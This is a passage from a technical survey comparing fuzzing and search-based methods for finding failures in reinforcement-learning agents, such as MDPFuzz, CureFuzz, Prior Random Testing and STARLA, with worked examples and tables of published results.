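| Density of the sequence | 0.315 | 0.0017 |

The last row is p(s₀, s₁) × p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁), since p(s₀) cancels. MDPFuzz counts a sequence as new if its density is below a threshold τ, which Pang and colleagues set at 0.01, so the swerve is new and the steady drive isn't. Only the model of pairs can detect that moving from 0.1 to 1.5 metres within one second is rare. The distance of 1.5 metres is not especially rare by itself, as its density is about a third of that at the lane's centre.

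When the fuzzer finds a new sequence, it updates both models so that similar sequences no longer count as new. In an example by Pang's team, the update raises a sequence's density from 0.008 to 0.048. A later mutant with a similar episode can then enter the pool only if it lowers the return.

The standard way to fit a mixture model is to go through all the data again after every addition. MDPFuzz uses an online version that keeps only running averages. With an update weight γ of 0.01, the new average is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01 times the new value. In the driving example, one observation at 1.5 metres would move the average distance from 0 to 0.015. With several bell curves, the program divides each observation among them according to how well each curve fits it. The amount of computation per update doesn't depend on how many episodes came before.

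### Why the threshold hardly matters

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and found little difference in the number of failures. Most densities were either close to zero or infinite, so few lay between the thresholds.

The driving example suggests a reason. Each steady second multiplies the density by about 0.89, so after 100 states it is about 0.000004. This is below the threshold of 0.01, so an ordinary drive counts as new. If the program measured the distance in kilometres instead, each of the 100 factors would be 1,000 times larger, and the density would be about 4 × 10²⁹⁴. After a few more seconds, it would exceed the largest number that standard floating-point arithmetic can hold. The computer would then record infinity, and the episode could not count as new, whatever the car did.

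The original code partly avoids this by capping each ratio p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ) at 1, which the published algorithm doesn't do. The cap stops the product from growing without limit, but not from shrinking towards zero.

To use this measure, a tester can rescale every variable to the same range and average the logarithm of the conditional densities over the steps, so that episodes of different lengths are comparable. The fuzzer could count the least likely 5% of recent episodes as new instead of using a fixed threshold. Averaging dilutes the effect of a single odd move in a long episode, so it also helps to record the lowest single-step value in each episode.

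### The original experiment and its replication

To test the novelty measure, Pang's team ran the search with and without it on each of their five models, for 12 hours each time and from the same initial pool. The search with the measure found more failures on every model. They also plotted the density models from the CARLA runs and found that the search with the measure had covered a larger area. The plot is weaker evidence than the failure counts because it shows the same density models that guided the search.

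The comparison of failure counts may have been unfair too. The released code included a version without novelty only for BipedalWalker, and that version still calculated every density before ignoring it. When the replication team asked about the other tasks, Pang's team suggested changing the same line there. The replication team suspects that the published comparison was run this way, which would mean that the version without novelty used part of its testing time to calculate densities it then ignored.

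The replication team fixed the bugs in the original code and added a version that actually skipped the densities. They ran both versions on four tasks, three times each. The version without novelty found more failures on ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and Coop Navi, where it needed less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in twelve. On CARLA, however, MDPFuzz found more failures.

The team then rewrote the fuzzer from the published description and added three tasks and random testing. Each method had 5,000 tests per run, so MDPFuzz couldn't do worse merely because it was slow. For the fuzzers, the 5,000 included the tests needed to fill a pool of 1,000 seeds. The team repeated every run five times, or three times for CARLA.

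| Task | Agent | Failures found without novelty, compared with MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | networks trained on labelled examples | 175% more |
| CARLA | driving agent | 33% more |
| BipedalWalker | TQC | no clear difference |
| Coop Navi | multi-agent reinforcement learning | no clear difference |
| Cart Pole | Q-learning | no clear difference |
| Taxi | Q-learning | no clear difference |
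| Lunar Lander | ready-made agent from the Stable-Baselines3 library | no clear difference |

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on every task except Lunar Lander, where all three methods did equally well. The benefit therefore came from mutating seeds and using the return to guide the search. On every task except CARLA, calculating novelty more than doubled MDPFuzz's total running time.

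The settings don't seem to be the cause. The team tried 20 combinations of the number of bell curves and the update weight. None was best across the tasks, though smaller values helped slightly in some.

Seeking novel behaviour is also supposed to produce more varied failures, but the evidence for this is no better. When the team projected the initial states that led to failure onto two dimensions, the three methods' failures overlapped in four of the seven tasks. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found a broad spread of failures, while both fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters. Such projections can distort distances, especially for CARLA, where each initial state consists of 406 numbers.

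The tie on Lunar Lander, where the failures are clustered, should be interpreted with some caution. At a failure rate of about 0.5%, 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures, and chance alone would make that number vary by about 5 from run to run. With five runs of each method, a fuzzer that found 20% more failures than random testing could easily appear tied with it, though one that found twice as many should have been clearly ahead.

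No agent in the table is confirmed to be a DQN. The Cart Pole and Taxi agents come closest, but for them the study cites the original Q-learning algorithm, which stores its values in a lookup table. It doesn't name the algorithm behind the Lunar Lander agent. The novelty measure uses only the sequence of states, so it applies to a DQN agent in the same way, but the study didn't test whether it helps there. Kang and colleagues, who did test a DQN agent, cite the replication as their reason for using an updated version of MDPFuzz.

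### Why CARLA gave two answers

On CARLA, MDPFuzz found more failures than the version without novelty when using the repaired original code, but fewer in the rewrite. Speed doesn't explain this conflict. With the original code, the version without novelty ran as many tests in 16 hours as MDPFuzz did in 24, so MDPFuzz found more failures despite running fewer tests. In the rewrite, both ran the same number of tests.

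To calculate novelty, the original code caps the ratios, updates the single-state model with only the first state of a new episode, and updates the model of pairs with a tenth of the episode's states. The rewrite follows the published description, using every state and no cap. If the densities in the rewrite went to zero or infinity, its novelty condition would have accepted nearly everything or nearly nothing. The original code may have produced a more useful signal on CARLA because it departed from the description, but this is a guess, since the study didn't test the two changes separately.

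Chance could also explain the gap. CARLA has some randomness that the tester can't control, and both experiments used three runs. In the later comparison by Kang and colleagues, the number of failures MDPFuzz found on CARLA had a standard deviation equal to 55% of the average. If the replication's runs varied as much, a 33% gap between two averages of three runs would not be unusual.

Novelty guidance is still most likely to be worthwhile when the simulator is slow. An extra 0.25 seconds of calculation hardly matters when an episode takes 18 seconds, as in Kang's CARLA runs. In their Mountain Car runs an episode took 0.07 seconds, so the same calculation would make each test 4.6 times as long. Mountain Car's states have only two numbers and would take less time to process, but even an extra 0.07 seconds per episode would halve the number of tests run in the same time.

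### CureFuzz: novelty as prediction error

CureFuzz replaces the density models with two small, randomly initialised neural networks that have the same structure. The fuzzer keeps the first network, the target, fixed and trains the second, the predictor, to reproduce the target's outputs for states from earlier episodes. These outputs are arbitrary, and the predictor learns to match them only for states similar to those it was trained on.

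The novelty of a state is the squared difference between the outputs of the target T and the predictor P:

novelty(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

If the target's output for some state is 0.8 and the predictor's is 0.3, the novelty is 0.25. After training on a few similar states, the predictor's output might be 0.7, which would reduce the novelty to 0.01. An episode's novelty is the average over its states, so unlike MDPFuzz's density, it doesn't explode or vanish in long episodes. He and colleagues, who built CureFuzz, call this measure curiosity and took it from random network distillation, a method that rewards reinforcement-learning agents for exploring.

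Much like MDPFuzz, CureFuzz keeps a mutant if the episode's novelty exceeds a threshold or if the return is lower than the parent's. CureFuzz also gives novel seeds more energy, so it chooses them more often. In MDPFuzz, novelty doesn't affect how often the fuzzer chooses a seed once it is in the pool.

He and colleagues ran CureFuzz for 12 hours on each of the five models that Pang's team used, and repeated each run five times. They compared it with MDPFuzz, a version of CureFuzz without the novelty measure, and a diffusion-based generator of initial states, explained later in this section. The table gives the average number of failures.

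| Task and agent | MDPFuzz | Diffusion generator | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu, labelled examples | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi, multi-agent | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker, TQC | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz found more failures than MDPFuzz on every task, and removing the novelty measure cut its total by between 44% and 84%. It also found more kinds of failure. When the team divided each variable into 100 bins and counted failures in the same bin for every variable as one, CureFuzz found 89 distinct failures for the first CARLA agent and MDPFuzz found 30.

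This is the strongest published evidence for novelty guidance, and it seems to contradict the replication of MDPFuzz. Part of the explanation may be that CureFuzz's own calculations took between 0.005 and 0.011 seconds per test, compared with 0.03 to 0.99 seconds for MDPFuzz. CureFuzz also gives novelty a larger role in choosing seeds, which may contribute to the difference.

But the experiment had no random-testing baseline, and its copy of MDPFuzz came from the original code, in which the replication later found bugs. None of the five models was a DQN agent. When Kang and colleagues ran CureFuzz on their DQN agent for Mountain Car, it found far fewer failures than random testing. However, it also ran out of seeds early, so the result is weak evidence about the curiosity measure itself.

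For Mountain Car, a tester can get a similar signal without a network. The tester can divide position and velocity into 20 bands each, giving 400 cells, and have the fuzzer count how often episodes have visited each one. A mutant is novel if its episode enters a cell that few earlier episodes reached. This takes almost no time. He's team points out that counting works poorly with many variables, because nearly every state then falls into a cell of its own, but this isn't a problem with two variables.

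### SeqDivFuzz: stopping familiar episodes early

Unlike the fuzzers above, which measure novelty after an episode has finished, SeqDivFuzz measures it during the episode. It stops the episode if it resembles earlier ones too closely, which leaves more time to test other initial states.

Before fuzzing begins, the tool trains a model to estimate how similar two state sequences are. Kang and colleagues describe it as a Siamese network, which passes both sequences through the same neural network and compares the results. During a test, the fuzzer pauses at set checkpoints and compares the sequence of states so far with a sample of reference sequences. It then continues or ends the episode based on a vote over these comparisons.

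The Markov property partly justifies this method. In a deterministic task, if the agent reaches exactly the same state as in an earlier episode, everything after that will be the same, so stopping there loses nothing unless the step limit affects the outcome. But two episodes are seldom identical, only similar, and near a failing region a small difference can determine whether the agent passes or fails.

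Stopping episodes early helps find more failures only if the early judgement is accurate enough. Suppose every episode would last 200 steps, and the fuzzer stops half of them at step 50. The average length falls to 125 steps, so the fuzzer can run 1.6 times as many episodes in the same number of steps. If it stops half of the failing episodes too, it will find only 0.8 times as many failures as before. To find more, it has to let more than 62.5% of the failing episodes continue. That could be difficult in Mountain Car, because a car that runs out of time may look much like a slow but successful one for most of the episode.

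In Kang's comparison, SeqDivFuzz found fewer failures than random testing on all three tasks, but its failures on BipedalWalker came from an average of eight clusters of initial states, compared with two for random testing. SeqDivFuzz too ran out of seeds on Mountain Car and BipedalWalker, so its low totals there don't reflect the effect of early stopping alone.

### Quality-diversity search: one start for each kind of behaviour

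A tester can also decide in advance which differences in behaviour matter. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should look for informative and varied failures instead of as many as possible. They adapted quality-diversity search, a type of evolutionary algorithm that roboticists use to find many different ways of doing a task well.

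The tester first chooses a few numbers that describe how the agent behaved in an episode. These define a grid in which each cell stands for one kind of behaviour. In the best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, each cell holds the single best solution found so far. For testing, the best start is the one with the lowest return:

x*(b) = the start x with the lowest return, among those whose episode shows behaviour b

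The fuzzer picks an initial state from the grid, mutates it, runs the agent from the mutated state and finds the cell the episode belongs to. If the cell is empty, the fuzzer stores the new state there regardless of its return. If the cell is occupied, the fuzzer keeps whichever of the two states has the lower return.

In Mountain Car, the two numbers could be the car's leftmost position, grouped into bands of 0.1, and the number of times it changes direction. The returns and paths below are invented, and the fuzzer tests the starts in the order shown.

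| Start | Return | Leftmost position | Changes of direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.51, 0) | −124 | −1.15 | 2 | fills an empty cell |
| (−0.49, 0) | −137 | −1.12 | 2 | replaces the first start |
| (−0.52, 0) | −121 | −1.16 | 2 | dropped |
| (−0.36, 0) | −92 | −1.01 | 1 | fills an empty cell |

The first three starts compete for one cell, so a large family of similar episodes can't fill the pool. The last start gets a place despite having the best return of the four, because no earlier episode behaved like it.

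Mazouni's team compared two quality-diversity algorithms with MDPFuzz on three tasks. The quality-diversity algorithms found more varied failures without using more tests. They need no access to the agent's network, so they work on any policy. The team fixed all randomness in these experiments, so each start always led to the same behaviour and therefore to the same cell.

The results depend on the choice of grid. If the tester had chosen the car's final position instead, every successful episode would fall into nearly the same cell. He et al. left a related tool, DeepHyperion, out of their comparison because it requires an expert to choose the features, and they had none ready for their tasks. In a complex simulator, choosing the features may take longer than setting up the rest of the fuzzer.

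The rule for replacing starts can also discard failures. In Mountain Car this is harmless, because a failed episode has a return of −200 and no successful episode can have a lower one. In Lunar Lander, Lin's agent earned low returns for some safe landings, so a safe landing could replace a crash with a higher return. The tester should therefore save every failing start in a separate list. The list also keeps all the failures that share a cell, whereas the grid keeps only one of them.

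In Kang's comparison, this method found slightly fewer failures than random testing on Mountain Car and BipedalWalker, but more on CARLA. A grid makes more sense for learning how many ways the agent can fail than for collecting failures quickly.

### Generating starts with a diffusion model

The methods so far need seeds to mutate. *Generative Model Based Testing on Decision Making Policies* (2023) describes a framework that generates complete initial states with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to real examples, and the network learns to remove it. To create a new example, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network to clean it up in many small steps.

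The framework first trains the model on normal test cases, so that it learns which values of the variables occur together. This helps in tasks such as CARLA, where changing each variable separately could put two cars in the same place. The framework then fine-tunes the model with a reward for novelty, so that it generates more initial states whose episodes end in unfamiliar states.

In the tests by He and colleagues, this generator found more failures than MDPFuzz on four of the five models. On Coop Navi, it also found more than twice as many as CureFuzz. In a plot of those failures, many of the agents were close to the edges of the allowed range, while CureFuzz's failures were more spread out. The generator covered less of the state space than CureFuzz. But when He's team divided each variable into five bins, the generator's failures fell into more distinct cells, about 105 compared with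 84.

The novelty measure depends only on the final state, so it treats two episodes that reach the same place by very different routes as the same. This would be a serious weakness in Mountain Car, where every successful episode ends at the flag and the final states differ only in the car's speed. The generator also has to retrain its model repeatedly. In Kang's comparison, the generator found fewer failures than random testing on the two faster tasks and slightly more on CARLA.

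### Why neuron coverage is a doubtful guide

A tester with access to a DQN agent's network might prefer to measure novelty inside it. A fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would keep any initial state whose episode activates a neuron that no earlier episode had activated. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that this method relies on an unstated assumption that higher coverage produces better tests.

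In Mountain Car, the measure quickly stops being informative. The network takes a position and a velocity as input, and in the most common design, each first-layer neuron is active on one side of a straight line through the plane of these two values and inactive on the other. A car that rocks back and forth crosses most of these lines in a single episode. After a few episodes, nearly every first-layer neuron that can be active has been, so a failing start near (−0.3, 0) would add nothing to the measure.

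Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020), in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, measured neuron coverage in two DQN agents with different network structures for Mountain Car. They trained each agent five times for 1,000 episodes and recorded which neurons were active at every step.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage reached in training | 95% | 86% |
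| Test episodes that reached the flag | 42% | 77% |
| Correlation between coverage and return | −0.06 | −0.56 |

The agent with higher neuron coverage in training was less successful, so Trujillo's team concluded that good coverage doesn't necessarily mean success. They attributed the negative correlation to exploration, since an agent that tries many useless actions activates more neurons and earns less reward.

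If exploration produced the negative correlation between coverage and return, the correlation won't help a fuzzer find low returns in a trained agent, which no longer explores. Agent A shows almost no relation between the two, so a tester couldn't rely on one in a new network. The study gives reason to doubt coverage as a measure for the kind of agent considered here, but it didn't test coverage-guided fuzzing, because it never used coverage to search for failing starts.

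Later work also gives reason to doubt neuron coverage as a guide. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, a 2024 workshop paper, compares several ways of selecting tests for an agent that plays Super Mario Bros. and reports that the better selections exposed more failures without reaching high neuron coverage. For image classifiers, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier study that had questioned the measure, added another set of images, and confirmed the earlier study's conclusion.

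Pang and colleagues rejected neuron coverage for MDPFuzz partly because most such measures evaluate a single input at a time. But neuron activations in the team's five models did differ between failing and normal episodes. A plot showed a clear boundary between the two groups, while episodes from randomly mutated starts mostly mixed with the normal ones. The useful information was the combination of neurons active together, which a count of active neurons does not record.

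## Searching when the return gives no warning of failure

A fuzzer guided by the return relies on the agent earning lower returns as its initial state gets closer to one that makes it fail. Lin and colleagues checked this by mapping the return over the initial states of four tasks. In each of the three smaller tasks, they ran the agent from 10,000 random initial states and coloured each state by its return. For Humanoid, they ran the agent from 100,000 initial states and plotted the 10,000 with the lowest returns against the two of the task's 47 variables in which failures clustered most.

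| Task | Agent | Returns of the passing starts | Where the agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | PPO | all 500 | the left edge of the range |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | low in the middle | the lower right |
| Mountain Car | TQC | low around the failures | near position −0.3, velocity 0 |
| Humanoid | DSAC-T | medium near some failures, high near others | the lower right and upper left |

Mountain Car is the only environment where a fuzzer can reliably reach the failures by following the map. The Cart Pole map has nothing for it to follow, and following the Lunar Lander map moves it away from the failures.

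These maps describe particular agents, so a DQN agent's map could look different. A tester can map the agent before choosing a method. Kang's team measured 0.07 seconds per episode for Mountain Car. At that rate, 10,000 episodes take about 12 minutes, and they also serve as random tests.

### Prior Random Testing

Lin's team proposes Prior Random Testing (PRT), which does not use the return. The tester uses the rules of the task to identify the hardest initial states. The program then spreads its tests as evenly as it can over the range of initial states, giving priority to the hard region. PRT is black-box and works on any policy.

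For Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Humanoid, the team named the corners of the range, where the agent starts furthest from a stable state. For Mountain Car, they named the middle, at position −0.5 and velocity 0. They suggest similar rules for other tasks, such as putting more vehicles on the road in CARLA or placing the taxi, passenger and destination far apart in Taxi.

The even spacing comes from adaptive random testing, an older method for ordinary software. It assumes that failing inputs form connected regions, so an input far from every passing test is more likely to fail than one close to a passing test.

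Suppose an initial state has one variable between 0 and 1, and the agent has passed when started from 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The best candidates to test next are the midpoints between neighboring tested values and the untested end of the range, 1.

| Candidate | Distance to the nearest test |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 |

PRT tests 1 next. The midpoint between 0.7 and 1 is only 0.15 from the nearest tested point, so PRT then tests 0.5.

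The example also shows why PRT favours the edges. A new test at the edge is the gap's full width away from the nearest existing test, whereas a new test between two existing ones can be at most half the gap's width from the nearer one.

This suits tasks whose hardest starts are at the edges. For Mountain Car, the team reversed each half of the range. A generated position t becomes −1.5 − t in the left half and −0.5 − t in the right half. Both edges, −1 and 0, become −0.5, and positions near the middle move to the edges. The same reversal sends extreme velocities to 0.

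With several variables, finding the point furthest from all earlier tests takes too much computation, so PRT sets one variable at a time. Suppose it has generated 99 tests with two variables:

1. It finds the largest gap in each variable, as a share of that variable's range, and picks the variable with the larger one.
2. It places the new test's value for that variable in the gap.
3. It keeps only the earlier tests closest to the new value. The share it keeps is 100^(−1/2), or 10%, which leaves about ten tests.
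4. It finds the largest gap among those ten in the other variable and places the second value there.

The program also randomly shifts each value from the ideal point. The shift is u^λ times the largest shift allowed, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the value is equally likely to land anywhere in the gap. The team used λ = 20, which keeps 89% of the shifts below a tenth of the maximum.

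None of these steps uses the outcome of a test, so the program can write the whole list of starts before the agent runs. The tester can then divide the list among many machines. The drawback is that PRT doesn't search more closely around a failure once it has found one.

### Tests needed to find the first failure

Lin's team ran each method 20 times on each agent and counted the tests up to the first failure. The table gives the averages.

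| Method | Cart Pole (PPO) | Lunar Lander (PPO) | Mountain Car (TQC) | Humanoid (DSAC-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 62.65 | 70.15 | 444.3 | 524.9 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341.4 | 616.1 | 96.0 | 1,268.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2,182.6 | 613.5 | 1,502.4 | 1,116.6 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,616.5 | 566.9 | 656.1 | 1,789.3 |
| Diffusion generator | 657.5 | 836.3 | at least 96,192 | 4,008.2 |

PRT needed the fewest tests on every task except Mountain Car, where the return guided MDPFuzz directly to the failures. Even there, PRT found a failure sooner, in 2.2 seconds compared with 4.7, because it does little computation. MDPFuzz's count of 96 also excludes the 2,000 passing starts it received beforehand.

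The diffusion generator found a Mountain Car failure in only one of its 20 runs, and the team stopped the other 19 after 100,000 tests each. On Humanoid, the team switched off MDPFuzz's novelty measure because it took about 553 seconds to analyse a single test.

The Humanoid result is the weakest. PRT's lead there was not statistically significant against CureFuzz (p = 0.21) or quality-diversity search (p = 0.17). A randomly chosen CureFuzz run takes longer than a randomly chosen PRT run only about 58% of the time. PRT's average is better largely because it avoided very long searches. Its longest run took 1,461 tests, compared with 7,858 for CureFuzz.

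The experiment didn't separate the effect of spacing tests evenly from the effect of naming the hard starts, but simple arithmetic can help. Suppose the failures form one block that covers a share p of the range and could be anywhere in it. Each passing test rules out at most a share p of the block's possible positions, so even perfectly spaced testing needs about 1/(2p) tests on average to find a failure, half as many as random testing.

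| Task | Best possible from spacing alone | PRT |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 221 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 305 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 893 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 446 | 525 |

On the first three tasks, PRT did better than spacing alone could explain, so knowing where to look must have helped. This was true even on Mountain Car, where the team's guess was partly wrong. They correctly predicted that the agent would fail at very low speeds, but it failed at position −0.3 instead of −0.5.

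The choice of ranges probably helped PRT. Lin's team widened the default ranges, which made the edges much harder than the middle. In Cart Pole's default range, every variable is within 0.05 of zero, so the corners are only slightly harder than the centre, and PRT's preference for corners would probably help less.

### Blocks and scattered points

How well a method like PRT works depends on the shape of the failing regions. Suppose the failing states form one block that covers 5% of a one-variable range. Twenty evenly spaced tests are certain to hit it, while 20 random tests have a 64% chance. If the same 5% is instead split into a hundred tiny regions scattered at random, both methods have about a 64% chance.

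To see which shapes occur, Lin's team used PRT to generate up to 100,000 tests for each of nine agents. They trained the Cart Pole agents with A2C, PPO and QR-DQN, the Lunar Lander agents with SAC, TD3 and PPO, and the Mountain Car agents with DDPG, TRPO and TQC. They left out Humanoid because 100,000 tests are far too few to show shapes in 47 dimensions.

The team found block-shaped failures in the regions it had identified as hard, and the pattern held across algorithms within each task. It also found isolated failures elsewhere, which PRT was slow to reach because it could find them only through its even coverage. These scattered failures are a reason to test easier starts as well as the hardest ones, since Eniser's team showed that an agent can succeed from a hard start and fail from an easier one.

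QR-DQN (quantile regression DQN) is the closest of these algorithms to an ordinary DQN. Its network estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of only their average. The finding suggests that the same hard starts are worth testing first on a DQN agent for Cart Pole. But the comparison of methods didn't include the QR-DQN agent, so the figure of 62.65 tests applies only to the PPO agent.

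### STARLA: a search guided by Q-values

A DQN agent's Q-values can also guide the search. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) designed STARLA to learn which combinations of states lead to a failure. They tested it on two DQN agents, one for Cart Pole and one for Mountain Car.

**Grouping the states.** Almost every state in an episode is unique, which makes it hard to learn from a few thousand episodes. STARLA therefore treats two states as the same if the network gives them similar Q-values for every action. It divides each Q-value by a number d, rounds up, and groups states whose rounded values match for every action. Here is an invented example for Mountain Car with d = 1.

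| State | Q-values (left, none, right) | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| A | −68.5, −67.6, −66.9 | −68, −67, −66 |
| B | −68.9, −67.2, −66.3 | −68, −67, −66 |
| C | −68.5, −67.6, −67.1 | −68, −67, −67 |

A and B are in the same group. C is closer to A than B is, but a difference of 0.2 puts C on the other side of a rounding boundary.

The choice of d matters a great deal. The team chose d = 1 for Cart Pole, which reduced about 250,000 states to 1,035 groups, and d = 500 for Mountain Car, which left 93 groups. The Mountain Car value is a poor one to copy, because the reward over an ordinary 200-step episode is never below −200, so accurate Q-values would all round to the same number, putting every state in one group. The team's network must have produced much larger values.

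STARLA represents each episode as a list of zeros and ones that records which groups the episode visited. It then trains a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to estimate from this list the probability that the episode contains a fault. For Cart Pole, it trained the forest on 1,500 episodes from random starts and 611 from the agent's own training, with later training episodes more likely to be included.

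The forest classified 97% of held-out episodes correctly for Cart Pole and 99% for Mountain Car. With d = 0.005, its accuracy on Cart Pole was only 63%, no better than always answering "no fault". The forest looks at the whole episode, including the last states before the fault, so even the best figures don't mean that it can predict a failure from the start.

**Searching over episodes.** STARLA applies a genetic algorithm to whole episodes. It looks for episodes with a low return, a high predicted probability of a fault, or many states in which the agent only slightly preferred its chosen action to the next best one. It makes new episodes in two ways:

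- **Crossover** cuts two episodes at states from the same group and swaps their endings, without running the agent.
- **Mutation** slightly changes one state partway through an episode, such as the angle of the pole, and runs the agent from there.

After at most ten generations, STARLA replays the most promising episodes to see whether they can really happen. If the agent chooses a different action from the one in the stored episode, STARLA shows the agent the stored state instead of the real one. STARLA discards the episode only if the agent still chooses a different action.

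STARLA therefore searches the initial states very little. It uses random starts for the first population and makes every later change partway through an episode. Some of the faults it finds may depend on a false observation during the replay, which would make them closer to the results of adversarial testing.

Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the substitution by noting that the real and stored states were usually similar. In Mountain Car, 99% of the pairs had a cosine distance below 0.25. But cosine distance hardly distinguishes between states in this task, because the position is much larger than the velocity. A car at −0.2 moving right at 0.05 and one at −1.1 moving left at 0.05 have a cosine distance of 0.04.

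A tester who wants initial states can start new episodes from the mutated states in the failures STARLA finds. The tester still needs to check that each state is solvable.

### STARLA's results on DQN agents

The team compared STARLA with random testing over 20 runs, allowing both the same number of episodes. They made the comparison once without counting the 1,500 episodes in STARLA's initial population and once counting them.

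| Task and budget | Episodes | Faults, STARLA | Faults, random testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, population free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart Pole, population counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car, population free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car, population counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

All four gains were statistically significant, and evidence from real DQN agents is rare. But these agents were unreliable, with faults in about 33% of random episodes in Cart Pole and 13% in Mountain Car. The Cart Pole agent kept the pole up for an average of only 124 of 200 steps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an agent that fails from one start in a thousand, which would also give the random forest very few faults to learn from.

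The team's definitions of a fault are also unusual. In Cart Pole, they counted the cart leaving the track as a fault, but not the pole falling. In Mountain Car, they changed the rules so that touching the left border ended the episode, and they counted that as a fault instead of running out of time. A policy that is perfect under the ordinary rules could fail this test.

STARLA took 65 minutes on average for Mountain Car. In that time, a tester could run about 56,000 random episodes at the speed Kang's team measured, and would find over 7,000 faults if the fault rate stayed the same. Zolfagharian's team concedes that random testing may do better when the simulator is fast.

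### Learning from earlier failures

A reliable agent seldom fails, so its test results show little about where it fails, but it failed often during training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues used those training failures to build a failure predictor, a model that estimates the probability of failure from the initial conditions alone. The tester draws many random starts, scores them with the predictor and runs the agent only from those with the highest scores. In two experiments, this method found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than standard evaluation.

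The tool Indago adds a search. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a small neural network on initial states labelled "pass" or "fail" in the agent's training log. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the agent acted almost at random and failed from nearly any initial state. They also gave failures more weight. With 200 failures among 10,000 episodes, each failure has a weight of 10,000 / (2 × 200) = 25 and each pass a weight of 0.51.

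Indago then repeatedly mutates an initial state to raise the predicted probability of failure. It can begin from a random initial state or from one where the agent failed in training. It can also use the predictor's gradient to choose which variable to change. This gradient concerns the outcome of the whole episode, unlike the Q-network's gradient at the initial state. The method needs no Q-values and works on any policy with a training log.

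The predictors were not very accurate. In a parking task, only 24% of the starts that the predictor labelled as failures actually led to failure, and it identified only 17% of all failures. Indago still found 50% more failures overall than Uesato's sampling method. The parking agent used TQC with hindsight experience replay, the walking humanoid used TQC and the driving agent used SAC, so none of the three was a DQN.

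Later projects changed parts of Indago. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) added a second search goal, finding varied initial states. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Braszczyński, 2025) represented each parking layout as a small grid and used a convolutional network, a type designed for images, as the predictor. With these changes, the search found an average of 25.76 failures per run, compared with 14.98 with the original network.

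### Measuring near misses

When the training log contained too few failures, Biagiola and Tonella trained the predictor on how close each episode came to failing. For the humanoid, they recorded how close the torso came to the height that counts as a fall. For driving, they used the car's greatest distance from the centre of the road.

The same idea could solve the problem of identical returns in Cart Pole. For each step, a tester can calculate how much of the allowed position and angle is left, and keep the lowest value from the episode:

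margin = the lowest value of 1 − |x|/2.4 or 1 − |θ|/12°

Suppose the agent passes from two starts and stays near the centre of the track both times. In one episode the pole leans at most 3°, and in the other it reaches 11°. Both returns are 500, but the margins are 0.75 and 0.08. A fuzzer could use the margin instead of the return to choose seeds and decide which mutants to keep. It should ignore the first few steps, because otherwise a start near the edge of the track would get a low margin however well the agent recovered.

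### Old failures and repeated failures

Failures from training may be out of date. *DreamTest* reran the starts from three training logs with the finished agents and compared the outcomes.

| Task | Agent | Recorded failures that now passed | Recorded passes that now failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | hindsight experience replay | 71 of about 118 | 20 |
| Humanoid | TQC | 439 of about 746 | 406 |
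| DonkeyCar driving | SAC | 227 of about 594 | 291 |

In Parking and Humanoid, about 60% of the recorded failures no longer occurred. Randomness in the simulators may explain some of the changes, but a predictor trained on these logs learns partly about an earlier version of the agent.

A search that starts from recorded failures can return those same failures if they still occur, and a raw count will include them as discoveries. In DonkeyCar, a genetic search guided by the DreamTest predictor found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures in the log and only 3.8 were new. Scoring a fresh pool of 3,000 random starts and running the best 50 found 12.2 new failures.

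Two initial states count as the same only if every number matches to four decimal places, so a failure counted as new may be almost identical to a known one.

DreamTest's own predictor is a world model, a neural network trained to predict how an episode will unfold. It predicts both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, and it averages its failure estimates over several predicted episodes. The best searches with this model found 14.5 new failures in 50 tests on Parking, 21.5 on Humanoid and 12.2 on DonkeyCar. The best results with other predictors were 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference on Humanoid was not statistically significant.

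MDPFuzz and random testing found fewer than one new failure on Parking and DonkeyCar and at most four on Humanoid. This comparison puts MDPFuzz at a disadvantage, because 50 tests would barely fill a seed pool. The best results used ten models, each of which took about 20 minutes to train for Parking. Random testing would need about 1,000 tests to find 14.5 failures there, so training the models saves time in a single search only if a test takes more than about 12 seconds.

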